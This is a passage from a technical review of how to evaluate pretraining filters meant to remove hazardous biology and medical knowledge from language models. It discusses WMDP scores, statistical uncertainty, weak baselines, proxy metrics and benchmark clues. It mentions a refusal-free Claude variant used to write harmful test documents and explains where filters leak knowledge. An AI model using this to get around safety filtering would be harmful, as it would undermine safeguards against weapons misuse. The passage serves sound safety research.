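Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they generated some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote the harmful documents by answering WMDP questions, and the ordinary version wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier finds with the share of its flagged documents that are harmful, and has a maximum of 1. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the highest score, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned classifier came second with 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the entire pretraining collection, so they used the fine-tuned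 classifier there, alone or combined with one of two other methods.

Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier alone as their filter. At a threshold of 0.939, it lowered accuracy on WMDP by 2.9 points, from 33.7 ± 0.4% to 30.8 ± 0.4%. They summarize this as a 33% reduction relative to the random baseline of 25%, because accuracy above chance fell by one third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Under the guessing model, the share of answers known fell from about 12% to about 8%.

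This way of reporting results uses a normalised score. If B is the baseline's accuracy and F the filtered model's,

R = (F − c)/(B − c)

A value of 1 means that the filter changed nothing, and 0 means that it left the model at chance. Normalised scores make it easier to compare tests with different chance levels, and they answer the natural question of how much knowledge a filter removed. But dividing by a small number magnifies any error. When the errors are independent and small compared with B − c, the standard error of R is approximately

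SE(R) = √(SE_F² + R² × SE_B²)/(B − c)

In Anthropic's experiment, R is 5.8/8.7 = 0.67. Chen and colleagues do not explain what the ± values are. If they are independent standard errors, SE(R) is √(0.4² + 0.67² × 0.4²)/8.7 = 0.055, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 22% to 44%. If they are already 95% margins, the interval is about 28% to 39%.

The standard errors may also be too small. One run on all 4,157 questions would have a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of questions and the model's guesses, and a run on a shorter version of the test would have a larger one. Averaging over several runs could reduce the part that comes from guessing, so a standard error of 0.4 is possible. But the 0.4 could also be the spread between runs, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument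 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. With a standard error of 0.7 for each model, the drop would still be significant, but the interval for the reduction would run from about 14% to 53%.

So the filter probably did remove some knowledge, but how much is far less certain. The interval leaves out two other sources of error. Chen and colleagues trained models at several thresholds and highlighted one, and if they chose it partly for its low WMDP score, chance may have exaggerated the effect. The estimate could instead be too low if some of the baseline's 8.7 points came from clues in the answer options. If clues accounted for 2 of those points and filtering did not affect them, the filter removed 2.9 of the remaining 6.7 points, or 43%.

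The same formula shows why normalised scores are useless for very weak baselines. With 1,200 questions, a 50% baseline and a perfect filter, the 95% margin for R is about ±0.10. With a 27% baseline, the margin is about ±1.2, which is too wide to distinguish a filter that removed everything from one that removed nothing.

### A better classifier and a higher score

In one combined filter, Chen and colleagues added the prompted Claude classifier, which had the highest F1, as a second step after the fine-tuned classifier. They expected this to improve the filter, but the model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on WMDP than the model trained on unfiltered data.

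They suggest that the synthetic test documents were unlike real pretraining documents. A classifier can recognize Claude's answers to WMDP questions very well and still miss the same information in a scientific paper or on a forum. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, and that a classifier learns to recognize it better from labelled examples. This is plausible and would explain why the combined filter failed to lower the score. If the second step cleared most of the documents the first flagged, the filtered dataset would have been almost the same as the unfiltered one.

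But a filter that misses harmful documents should leave the score unchanged, not raise it. The simplest explanation for the rise is noise. If the ± of 0.4 is a standard error and applies to these models too, two models with the same knowledge would often differ by up to 1.1 points. Because the baseline is only 8.7 points above chance, that difference changes the normalised score by 13%. A "slight" increase could easily be smaller than this. Both explanations could be true, since the second step may have cancelled most of the filter's effect, so that noise determined whether the measured score went up or down.

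Sindlinger and colleagues report a similar rise. They also removed sentences that help a model choose between words such as "himself" and "herself". Their smallest baseline scored 58.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, and filtering raised the score by 3.6 points. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference on 1,000 sentence pairs is about 2.2 points, so the rise is not statistically significant. With 130 million tokens instead of 68 million, the same filter lowered the score by 2.7 points.

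Filtering can also cause a real increase in scores. In the experiment on facts, Sindlinger and colleagues attribute some of the filtered model's gains to wrong answers becoming less tempting. A model that no longer connects Warsaw with capital cities may become more likely to choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Something similar could in principle happen on WMDP, or the replacement documents could have contained useful biology. Training more pairs with different seeds would show whether the rise in Anthropic's experiment was more than noise. Checking the second classifier on labelled pretraining documents would test Chen and colleagues' preferred explanation.

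### Reasons for a score at chance

A baseline can score at chance because the model is too small, or has trained too briefly, to learn facts in its training text. In that case, a larger model or a longer run will eventually raise the score. This is the usual reading of Rathi and Radford's footnote. Two other causes can produce the same score, and they need different remedies.

One reason a weak baseline can hide a filter's effect is that the model cannot handle the question format. A model fresh from pretraining has learned to continue text, and it may know a fact but be unable to match it to the letter of an answer option. Rathi and Radford therefore trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models further on about 122,000 questions from public datasets on reading, science and everyday reasoning. On held-out questions of the same kinds, accuracy rose from 23% to 66%. The models may have learned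 some new facts from this training, but most of the gain must have come from learning how to answer, because guessing alone would have scored above 23%. It gives 25% on questions with four options, and some questions had only two.

If the baseline scores at chance because it can't handle the multiple-choice format, the filter may have removed much knowledge that the test cannot measure. Researchers can check for this problem by asking the model questions in the same format about facts it certainly knows. If it fails those too, its score on the forget domain is weak evidence of what it knows. They can also use a measure that doesn't require choosing a letter, such as loss or cloze scoring.

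The other cause of a weak baseline is a training corpus with little text on the subject. Rathi and Radford first trained on FineWeb, a general collection of web pages, and even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on the relevant benchmarks. They switched to FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, to give the baseline enough biomedical text.

Sindlinger and colleagues report a similar problem. They wanted to test 7,731 facts, but in their sample of 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, only 601 of the facts had their two names appear together often enough for a model to plausibly learn them. The model trained on that sample got 3.6% of all the facts right. Another model, trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, where 3,221 of the facts had enough support, got 13.4% right. The second model did better with less text, so neither the number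 of tokens nor the model's size explains the first model's low score.

When a corpus contains few documents about a subject, removing them will barely change what the model can do. This result holds for that corpus, but it doesn't show that the filter would fail on one with more text about the subject. Counting the flagged documents before training gives some warning of this problem, although a low count may also mean that the classifier misses relevant text.

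A chance score in the filtered model is informative only if the baseline does better under the same conditions. After the same extra training on questions, Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and the baseline scored well above them, so the format alone cannot explain the difference. But once a filtered model reaches chance, the test can no longer show whether a stronger filter would remove more. On free-response questions, which have no options to pick from, they found that filtering tokens damaged medical answers much more than filtering documents did.

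### When "no harm to other subjects" means nothing

The same arithmetic applies to the retain domain. If the baseline scores 27% on a four-option test of general biology, the filter could remove all the model's knowledge of biology and lower the score by only 2 points, to chance. The researchers would probably find no significant difference and might conclude that the filter was harmless. If the baseline were at chance in both domains, they would conclude that the filter had no effect on the forget domain and did no damage elsewhere, but the scores wouldn't support either conclusion.

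Even with a better baseline, the absence of a significant drop is weak evidence that the filter preserved knowledge in the retain domain unless the researchers also report how large a drop they can rule out. If they will accept losing at most 10% of that knowledge, the largest acceptable drop for a 50% baseline on four-option questions is 2.5 points, because guessing alone scores 25%. Estimating the difference to within that margin takes about 3,000 questions if the scores are independent. For a 30% baseline, the margin shrinks to half a point and the test needs about 65,000 questions. Comparing the models' answers question by question reduces both numbers, but the weaker baseline still needs many times more questions.

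Chen and colleagues report no significant drop on any of their tests of harmless capabilities at the chosen threshold. They give these results only relative to the unfiltered model, so a reader cannot tell how far above chance the baseline scored. In some subjects, their evidence is still stronger than a null result alone. Filtering too aggressively mainly lowered scores on the chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, so the baseline had enough knowledge of those subjects for the test to detect a loss. For prose and code they measured perplexity, which has no floor set by random guessing. The mathematics results were noisier, with filtering lowering the score at some thresholds and raising it at others, so a moderate loss there could go undetected.

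Tests of quality filters have the same problem when the baseline model is too weak to show an improvement. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) compares a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on unfiltered text with three models of the same size trained on filtered text. On LAMBADA, every filter at least doubled the unfiltered model's score of 6.68, to between 13.43 and 18.46. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the unfiltered model scored 0 and the filtered ones only between 0.15 and 0.68, so these scores can't show whether any of the filters would help or harm a model that can solve such problems.

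## Measures that respond in small models

Benchmark accuracy depends only on which answer a model ranks first. As models improve, the probabilities they assign to the answers start to change long before the ranking does. A filter can change these probabilities too, so measuring them directly can sometimes reveal its effect in models that score at chance. However, the measures that respond earliest are also the least related to what people would use the model for.

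### Why loss falls smoothly while accuracy stays flat

Suppose that three models of increasing size answer the same four-option question, and that each gives the options these probabilities:

| Model | Correct answer | Wrong options | Loss on the correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 45%, 25%, 20% | 2.30 | wrong |
| Medium | 24% | 36%, 22%, 18% | 1.43 | wrong |
| Large | 40% | 30%, 18%, 12% | 0.92 | right |

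The loss falls at each step, but the result changes only when the correct answer becomes the most probable option. With four options, an answer with a probability below 25% is never the most probable, and one above 50% always is. Between those values, the result depends on how the other options divide the remaining probability. A correct answer at 40% is the most probable if the other three have 20% each, but not if one of them has the entire remaining 60%.

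Now suppose that a filter takes the medium model back to the small model's probabilities. This removes most of what the model had learned about the question and raises its loss on the correct answer by 0.88. Its benchmark accuracy stays the same because the model already got the question wrong before filtering.

Over a whole benchmark, accuracy rises above chance only when correct answers come first more often than luck would put them there.

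Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much information each scoring step loses. They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for every question, how closely the score followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. They then divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options:

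share of the correct answer = p(correct) / [p(correct) + p(wrong options)]

After this step, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the shares into right and wrong answers reduced the number further.

The cause is the probability of the wrong options. Like the probability of the correct answer, it tends to rise with compute, because a better model assigns more probability to all the plausible answers. But for any given probability of the correct answer, it can vary by several orders of magnitude, and averaging over many questions doesn't cancel this variation. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them had a probability close to the correct answer's.

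### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined "emergent abilities" as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Many readers concluded that nobody could forecast such abilities from small models. If that were true, researchers could learn little from experiments on small models about filters meant for large ones.

A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps came largely from the way researchers scored the answers. Some tests give credit only when the whole answer is exactly right. A model that gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability 0.5 gets the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. This rises to 2.8% at 0.7 per token and 35% at 0.9. Accuracy per token improves steadily, but a graph of exact answers looks flat and then rises steeply. The argument implies that a smoother measure should show the steady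 improvement.

Du, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and found that some thresholds remained. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and evaluated them on twelve tasks throughout training. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two versions of a school mathematics test), all three models scored no better than guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores, so size affected scores mainly through its effect on loss.

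They then replaced accuracy on the two exams with continuous measures. The probability of the correct answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, improved earlier, but only because the models became less confident in wrong answers. They hadn't learned which answers were right. Above the threshold, they did no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options 25%.

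The 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues helps to reconcile the two positions. It found that the Brier score follows compute more closely than accuracy, but less closely than the log probability of the correct answer, because the Brier score also depends on the wrong options. A continuous measure like this removes the jump caused by counting answers as right or wrong, but it still can't respond if the model doesn't prefer the correct answer to the wrong options. The log probability of the correct answer can keep improving even then.

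Later work partly supports the link with loss. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that models of different sizes learned to continue a sequence from earlier in the prompt at about the same loss, although larger models needed fewer training examples to learn this. The smallest model was a partial exception. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that emergent abilities depend on the training process as well as on scale. It also describes a proposed explanation in which parts of a network that memorize examples compete with parts that generalize.

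*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites two contrary findings. Liu and colleagues found that models with nearly the same loss differed substantially on downstream tasks, and Lourie and colleagues found that only about 39% of the tasks in an earlier study scaled predictably. Other groups have looked for earlier signs of an ability, either by estimating very small probabilities of solving a problem or by fine-tuning small models so that the ability appears sooner.

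Filtering experiments can't use a loss of 2.2 as a target, because filtering changes the training corpus, and Du and colleagues warn that losses are not directly comparable between corpora or tokenizers. Model size doesn't guarantee a usable score either. Du and colleagues also trained 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them scored close to chance on MMLU. The baseline of O'Brien and colleagues was only slightly larger than the biggest of these but scored 45%, probably because its training text was better selected and richer in science.

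### Five measures, from text loss to free answers

Loss on text about the filtered subject responds at the smallest model sizes. Measuring it takes only a sample of such text, and the model doesn't have to answer questions. Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical papers, the forget domain, and on biology papers, the closest retain subject. This let them compare filtered and unfiltered models at every size from 61 million parameters up. They also trained a series of 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same rise in medical loss, token filtering raised biology loss less than document filtering did. Each of these runs took about a twelfth of the compute of their largest model, and question benchmarks would have shown no difference at that size.

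Text loss can understate how much knowledge a filter removes, because it averages over every token and most tokens in a medical paper are ordinary words. If 5% of the tokens require medical knowledge and a filter raises the loss on those tokens by 1, the average rises by only 0.05. Text loss can also overstate the effect. A model that has never trained on medical papers may predict them badly because their style and vocabulary are unfamiliar, even if it has learned the same facts elsewhere.

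The probability a model assigns to the correct answer is closer to a test of knowledge. It needs questions with known answers, but the model doesn't have to rank the correct answer first. This measure can also respond in very small models. Patel and colleagues report that in the DataDecide project, which trained models on 25 corpora, measures of this kind predicted over 80% of rankings on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the larger model's compute.

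Researchers risk mistaking a change in fluency for a change in knowledge. Suppose a filter lowers the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 1%, and the probability of each of three wrong options from 1% to 0.5%. The loss on the correct answer rises by 0.69, but its share of the four options' combined probability is still 40%. The model has become less likely to produce medical wording of any kind, but no worse at telling the right answer from the wrong ones. Researchers could see this from the share, but it is noisier than the loss because it depends on all four probabilities, so it makes sense to report both.

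Cloze scoring turns these probabilities into an accuracy. Rathi and Radford calculated the loss of each answer's text after the question and counted the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. This needs no instruction tuning, so it works on a model straight from pretraining. In their largest models, the results were similar to those from lettered questions, with the filtered models around chance on medicine and generally level with the baseline elsewhere. But cloze accuracy also has a chance level, so it can't show an effect of filtering when the baseline ranks the answers no better than guessing. The larger baseline in the weapons-biology study scored only 11 points above chance on the cloze version, compared with 18 on the multiple-choice version, although the two versions used somewhat different questions.

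Cloze results also depend on how researchers handle the length of the answers. Suppose one answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.2 each and another has six tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. Scoring by total probability would choose the short answer, at 4% compared with 1.6%, but scoring by loss per token would choose the long one. Some questions also make little sense without the list of options, such as those that ask which of several statements is false.

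Lettered multiple choice is closer to how people use a model, because the model has to read and compare the options. It usually requires instruction tuning and a larger model. The medical study needed 1.8 billion parameters, but that size will differ with other training text and subjects. The score also depends heavily on the tuning data. Rathi and Radford found that adding questions about stories, yes-or-no questions and questions about everyday physical tasks raised scores substantially, particularly on the US medical licensing exam. A filtered model and its baseline therefore need identical tuning, and even then a low score for both may reflect poor tuning.

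Free-form answers come closest to real use because the model isn't given options to choose from, but they also need the most preparation. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on about 460,000 examples of chat, then asked them medical questions that people commonly search for. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers for relevance, coherence and correctness. The paper gives two versions of the result for token filtering. In the main text, the filtered models are 10 times less correct than the baseline and 4 times less relevant and coherent. In a caption, they are up to 20 times less correct and 3 times less relevant and coherent. The effect is large in both versions, but such a ratio is unstable when the filtered model gets almost nothing right, because a few more correct answers could halve it.

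Free-form answers can also be bad for reasons unrelated to the subject. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". A small model may fall into such loops on any topic, so Rathi and Radford also tested general instructions, where filtering made little difference. This result makes a general breakdown unlikely, though it came from a single random seed. The grader can also be wrong. Some filtered models gave coherent but entirely false medical answers, and a grading model that rewards confident prose would score these too highly. Having doctors grade a sample would show how often this happens.

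### How loss masking exaggerates the loss

Rathi and Radford warn that measuring loss on medical text favours one of their own methods, loss masking. Under loss masking, the model is not trained to predict medical words, and the test measures how well it predicts those same words. Its loss will therefore rise almost automatically, whether or not it has learned anything about medicine.

Loss masking excludes the model's predictions of filtered words from the training loss but leaves the words in the text. If "diabetes" and "insulin" are masked in the sentence "Doctors treat diabetes with insulin, so patients learn to inject it", both words still help the model predict later ones. The model could learn something about how the two are related yet give "insulin" a very low probability. A multiple-choice question can reveal such knowledge because the options are in the prompt and the model only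 has to produce a letter, which the filter never masked.

The test text adds to the problem because the researchers removed unrelated tokens from it with the same labelling procedure that produced the training labels for their token filter. This makes the loss more sensitive to medical content, but it also concentrates the test on the kind of words that the filter had kept the model from being trained to predict. Any estimate based on loss, such as how much more compute a filtered model needs to match the baseline, has the same bias.

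Cloze scoring shares some of this bias, because the answers contain medical words. If masking lowers the probability of every option by a similar factor, the ranking stays the same, but masking may affect common and rare medical terms differently. Free answers also require the model to produce the masked words, but there a lower score partly reflects a real loss, since a user gets no help from knowledge that the model cannot express.

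For these reasons, Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models with questions. The token-filtered models scored near chance on the medical exams, so the filter had done more than stop them from producing certain words. They could use medical words from the prompt, but almost always used them wrongly. The gap between token filtering and document filtering was smaller on the questions than in the loss. Token filtering gave lower scores on the US licensing exam and the medical subjects of MMLU, but both methods left the models near chance on the third medical test.

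### Proxy metrics from expert solutions

Patel and colleagues look for a measure that responds as early as loss but is specific to a task. They take a solution to a problem, written by a person or a strong model, and run it through the model they want to assess, without having that model generate any text. They record how well the model's predictions match the next token at each point in the solution.

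They use ten basic statistics. These include the loss, the rank of the expert's token among the model's predictions, whether that token is among the model's top one, two, three or five, and the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. They average each statistic over the last 1,000 tokens of the solution in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare words or to places where the model is uncertain. If m is the statistic at token t and w is its weight, the score for one solution is

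Φ = Σ(w_t × m_t) / Σ(w_t)

Ten statistics and eight weightings give 80 proxy metrics, all from a single pass through the text.

Their test of data selection is the most relevant to filtering. It uses DataDecide models with 4 to 90 million parameters to predict how one-billion-parameter models trained on the same 25 corpora would rank on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The test measures decision accuracy, the share of pairs of corpora that the small models put in the same order as the large ones. Guessing would get 50%.

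The best proxy metric was top-five accuracy weighted toward common tokens. It reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about 0.001% of the compute of a one-billion-parameter model. Ranking the corpora equally well by the small models' plain benchmark accuracy took more than 10% of the larger model's compute, roughly 10,000 times as much. Patel and colleagues suggest that this is because a model too weak to solve a problem can still follow a solution, and how well it does so varies between corpora before the benchmark scores rise above the noise.

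The comparison with loss is less direct. In this test they compared their metric with rBridge, which calculates the loss on an expert model's solution and gives more weight to the tokens the expert considered likely. The new metric did better at almost every budget. They compared plain loss on web text in a separate experiment, with 18 reasoning models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and six difficult benchmarks. There they used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated:

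| Method of ranking the 18 models | Average rank correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| One proxy metric | 0.54 |
| Three proxy metrics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80, combined by a trained ranking model | 0.81 |

The low figure for loss should matter less in filtering studies. It came from models in six families, with different training data and different training after pretraining, and their loss was measured on general web text. A filtered model and its baseline share the same architecture and tokenizer, and researchers can measure their loss on text about the filtered subject, which makes loss a much fairer comparison.

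A third experiment used early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to predict its accuracy after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute alone. But proxy metrics gave the best prediction on only five of the ten benchmarks. On one set of easy science questions, their error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for loss.

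The 85% figure is probably somewhat optimistic because Patel and colleagues selected among the 80 metrics after the fact, as they acknowledge. The best of 80 will usually look better on the data used to choose it than on new data. They also found no metric that worked best everywhere. Researchers using this approach should choose the metric on one set of corpora and test it on another.

It is also not yet known whether proxy metrics can detect the effect of a removal filter. Ranking corpora by general ability is a different task from finding a gap in one subject. The metric that ranked corpora best gives more weight to common tokens, while a filter that removes virology mostly affects rare ones. Among the 18 reasoning models, the single metric that the selection procedure chose most often was top-one accuracy with more weight on rare tokens, which seems a better starting point for removal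 filtering. If the filter used loss masking, this metric would have the same bias as loss, because it also scores a model on predicting the words that it was not trained to predict.

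## How the choice of domain, training corpus and benchmark changes the finding

How much knowledge a filter can remove from a model depends on the subject, the training text and the model's size. The benchmark determines how much of that loss researchers can detect, and some benchmarks partly measure something other than knowledge.

### Medicine in place of weapons

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as their proxy domain because they could not afford to train models large enough to learn dangerous subjects. A harmless subject also makes the results easier to check. They published their filtered models' answers to questions about botulism, lung cancer and blood clots, so readers can judge how little the models know. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, had to black out parts of their prompts and withheld their dataset of filtered text as a precaution.

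The weapons-biology study also uses a proxy, though a closer one. WMDP's biology questions cover topics such as bioterrorism, viral vectors and virology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, but they test knowledge chosen to be harmless in itself. Neither study measures whether filtering would stop someone from making a weapon.

Researchers also have to decide what a proxy domain includes. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in their medical tests. It includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology, but leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology, public health and pregnancy. A developer who wanted to remove medicine in the everyday sense would have to delete more text, and would probably weaken the model more in neighbouring subjects.

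Some findings about medicine should carry over to weapons knowledge. When token filtering and document filtering reduced a model's medical ability by the same amount, token filtering reduced its ability in biology less. This is probably because only about half of the tokens in the documents that the classifier flagged were medical. Papers and web pages about dangerous biology probably contain just as much harmless text, so token filtering should have an advantage there too.

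The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, because medicine is so common. Rathi and Radford's document classifier labelled 18% of their training documents as medical, whereas the combined filter in the weapons-biology study, with a threshold of 0.5, flagged less than 1% of the web documents. Even if two classifiers have the same error rates, the one with the rarer target will delete a larger proportion of harmless text. For example, if a classifier finds 95% of the relevant documents and wrongly flags 5% of the others, about a fifth of the documents it deletes are harmless when 18% of all documents are relevant, but more than four fifths are harmless when only 1% are relevant.

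The baseline also learns less about a rare subject. At the compute-optimal ratio, Rathi and Radford's largest model trained on about 36 billion tokens, of which more than 3 billion were medical if the flagged documents were of average length. The WMDP team's whole collection of weapons-related papers has about 150 million tokens. A model may need to be much larger, or train for much longer, before a test can detect what it has learned from so little text.

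Labelling may also be harder. To label medical tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 medical features in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, but warn that a model of this size may lack suitable features for harder subjects. Labels for whole sentences or documents, which are easier to produce, worked almost as well, but they came from Claude Sonnet 4, which has far more medical knowledge than any model in the experiment. A developer filtering data for its most capable model has no similarly superior model to label the data.

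Rathi and Radford's classifier finds text about medicine, which is not always the text that teaches a model to do something with medicine. They expect some influential text to get past such a filter because its influence is hard to trace. This may be a bigger problem for weapons, where a person would need practical skills as well as facts. A guide to troubleshooting failed experiments might help that person without mentioning any pathogen.

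A developer who can run one large experiment on the real target can check directly whether medicine is a good proxy for it. If token filtering beats document filtering in medicine but not on the target, in a model large enough to measure filtering's effect there, the smaller experiments are a poor guide to the target.

### What the corpus contributes

Rathi and Radford switched from ordinary FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu to give the baseline enough medical knowledge to lose, but their result therefore applies only to a corpus of educational pages. On ordinary web text, the same filter at the same model size would probably have lowered the test scores less.

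O'Brien and colleagues enriched their corpus only in the final phase of training, when scientific papers made up 23% of the tokens, instruction data 20%, Wikipedia 7% and web text the other half. Most of the instruction data came from Flan, which includes many multiple-choice questions. Those questions are probably why the models could handle the multiple-choice format without separate instruction tuning, and why extra practice with it raised their WMDP scores by only about two points. A corpus without such text might have produced a baseline that had learned the biology but couldn't answer multiple-choice questions about it.

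The corpus also affects how to interpret the share of text that a filter removes, because document lengths vary. In the final phase, the scientific texts averaged about 370 tokens and the web pages about 1,220. The scientific texts made up 35% of the documents but only 23% of the tokens. The strong filter removed 9.36% of the documents in this phase, but if most of them were short scientific texts, it removed a smaller share of the tokens. If a study reports only the share of documents removed, readers can't tell how much text the filter removed.

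### What the WMDP score measures

Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues tested how well three large models could do when shown only the answer options, without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct answer 55% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51% and OLMo 2 32B 50%. They included Llama 3.3 because its training data ends before WMDP was released, so it could not have memorized the answers.

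All three models were right on the same 405 questions (32% of the total), which the 868-question version of the test leaves out. If each had guessed independently at its own success rate, all three would have been right on only about 14%, so they must have relied on many of the same clues.

To make the cloze set, O'Brien and colleagues went back to the full test and removed only the 197 questions that OpenAI's o3 classified as depending on the list of options. The remaining 1,076 include many that the three models had guessed.

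The apparent success of the filters depends on which questions are used:

| WMDP biology questions | Baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter | Share of score above chance removed by strong filter | Share removed by weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273, multiple choice | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% | 46% | 42% |
| 405 guessable from the options | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% | 50% | 34% |
| 868 others | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% | 47% | 51% |
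| 1,076 in cloze format | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% | all | 84% |

A reader of the multiple-choice results would conclude that filtering removed about half of the knowledge, but a reader of the cloze results would conclude that it removed nearly all of it. (O'Brien and colleagues give slightly different scores for the 868 questions in different parts of the study, with the baseline ranging from 42.97% to 43.55%.)

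The answer options in the 405 guessable questions must test some biology, because the strong filter lowered the score on these questions by 24 points, compared with less than 9 points on the other 868. Removing biology text would hardly matter if models answered them only with tricks such as choosing the longest option. In one published example, only one of the four options correctly describes how influenza viruses copy their genomes, so a model that knows this could choose it without seeing the question. Removing such questions makes the test harder to guess, but it also discards evidence about what the model knows.

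The other 868 questions also contain clues. Llama 3.3 got about 34% of them right from the answer options alone, a figure calculated by subtracting the 405 questions that all three models got right. The other two models got 27% and 29%. The filtered models scored 34% to 35%, about the same as Llama 3.3. This doesn't prove that the filtered models know nothing, because Llama 3.3 has ten times as many parameters as they do and is probably better at using clues. But much of their score above the 25% expected from chance could come from clues in the options.

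O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite weapons-related papers with false claims, hoping that the filtered models would learn wrong answers from them. One version contained subtle errors, and the other constantly brought up school-level cell biology. Training on these texts often raised the models' scores instead. False papers should not teach a model correct virology, so they suspect that the text made the models more familiar with biological language and better at exploiting clues in the tests.

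The cloze format avoids most of these problems but can understate what a model knows. Gemma-3 4B, a Google model, scored 52% on the 868 multiple-choice questions, 9 points more than the baseline. In cloze format it scored 36%, the same as the baseline. If Gemma's advantage comes from knowledge, the cloze format doesn't measure it, and could also miss some of what a filtered model still knows. A cautious reading is that the filters removed between half and all of the knowledge these tests can measure.

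### Near and distant subjects

Damage to the retain domain should appear first in subjects that share text with the forget domain, so Rathi and Radford tested subjects at different distances from medicine. They measured loss on biology papers and on papers in more distant subjects, such as physics, mathematics and philosophy. For question benchmarks, they divided MMLU into biology, other sciences and everything else. Token filtering lowered the biology score slightly and had no visible effect on the other two groups. If they had tested only the distant subjects, they would have found no damage.

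Some tests far from the filtered subject are almost certain to show no change. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation of an everyday situation, and deleting papers on viruses is unlikely to affect this. In the weapons-biology study, the baseline and four filtered models all scored between 55.4% and 55.9% on HellaSwag. Such a test can still check that filtering hasn't damaged the model in general, but it can't show that the filter left knowledge of nearby subjects intact.

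Averaging tests close to the filtered domain with distant ones can hide the damage from filtering. O'Brien and colleagues averaged MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physics) and LAMBADA (reading). The weak filter raised this average by 1.8 points, almost entirely because of the 7-point rise on LAMBADA, which is hard to attribute to filtering. The same average would have hidden a 7-point drop in biology.

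Developers can choose retain tests by ranking subjects by how much of their text the filter flags, then testing several at each level, with the most questions on the most heavily flagged subjects. For subjects closest to the boundary, developers must decide whether a lower score counts as success or damage, because no test can settle that. Rathi and Radford count virology as part of medicine, so they treat a lower virology score as a success. A developer who wants to keep a model useful to vaccine researchers would have to count at least some of the same loss as damage.

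### Signal and noise in a benchmark

A benchmark may cover the right subject and still be too erratic to compare two models. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a way to measure this. They define the signal as the spread of scores among models trained with similar compute, and the noise as the variation between the last few checkpoints (saved copies) of a single training run:

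signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score of the models

noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoints / their average score

The signal-to-noise ratio is the range of scores across models divided by the standard deviation of one model's score across its last checkpoints. For example, if 25 models score between 30% and 36%, and the standard deviation is half a percentage point, the ratio is 6/0.5 = 12.

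Comparing checkpoints from one training run takes less compute than repeating the run. Heineman and colleagues tested this substitute by training ten one-billion-parameter models with different starting values and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these runs, with an R² of 0.82 for the starting values and 0.86 for the data order. Comparing checkpoints can therefore help identify noisier benchmarks, but not necessarily predict how far two runs will differ. Scores can also vary considerably between checkpoints. On ARC Challenge, the scores of the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models covered a range of 1.7 points.

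They then tested whether the ratio predicts decision accuracy, using models trained on 25 corpora. Signal alone and noise alone were poor predictors, but the ratio explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks. These are some of their results for one-billion-parameter models:

| Benchmark | Ratio with the usual score | Ratio with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 64.6 |
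| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 |
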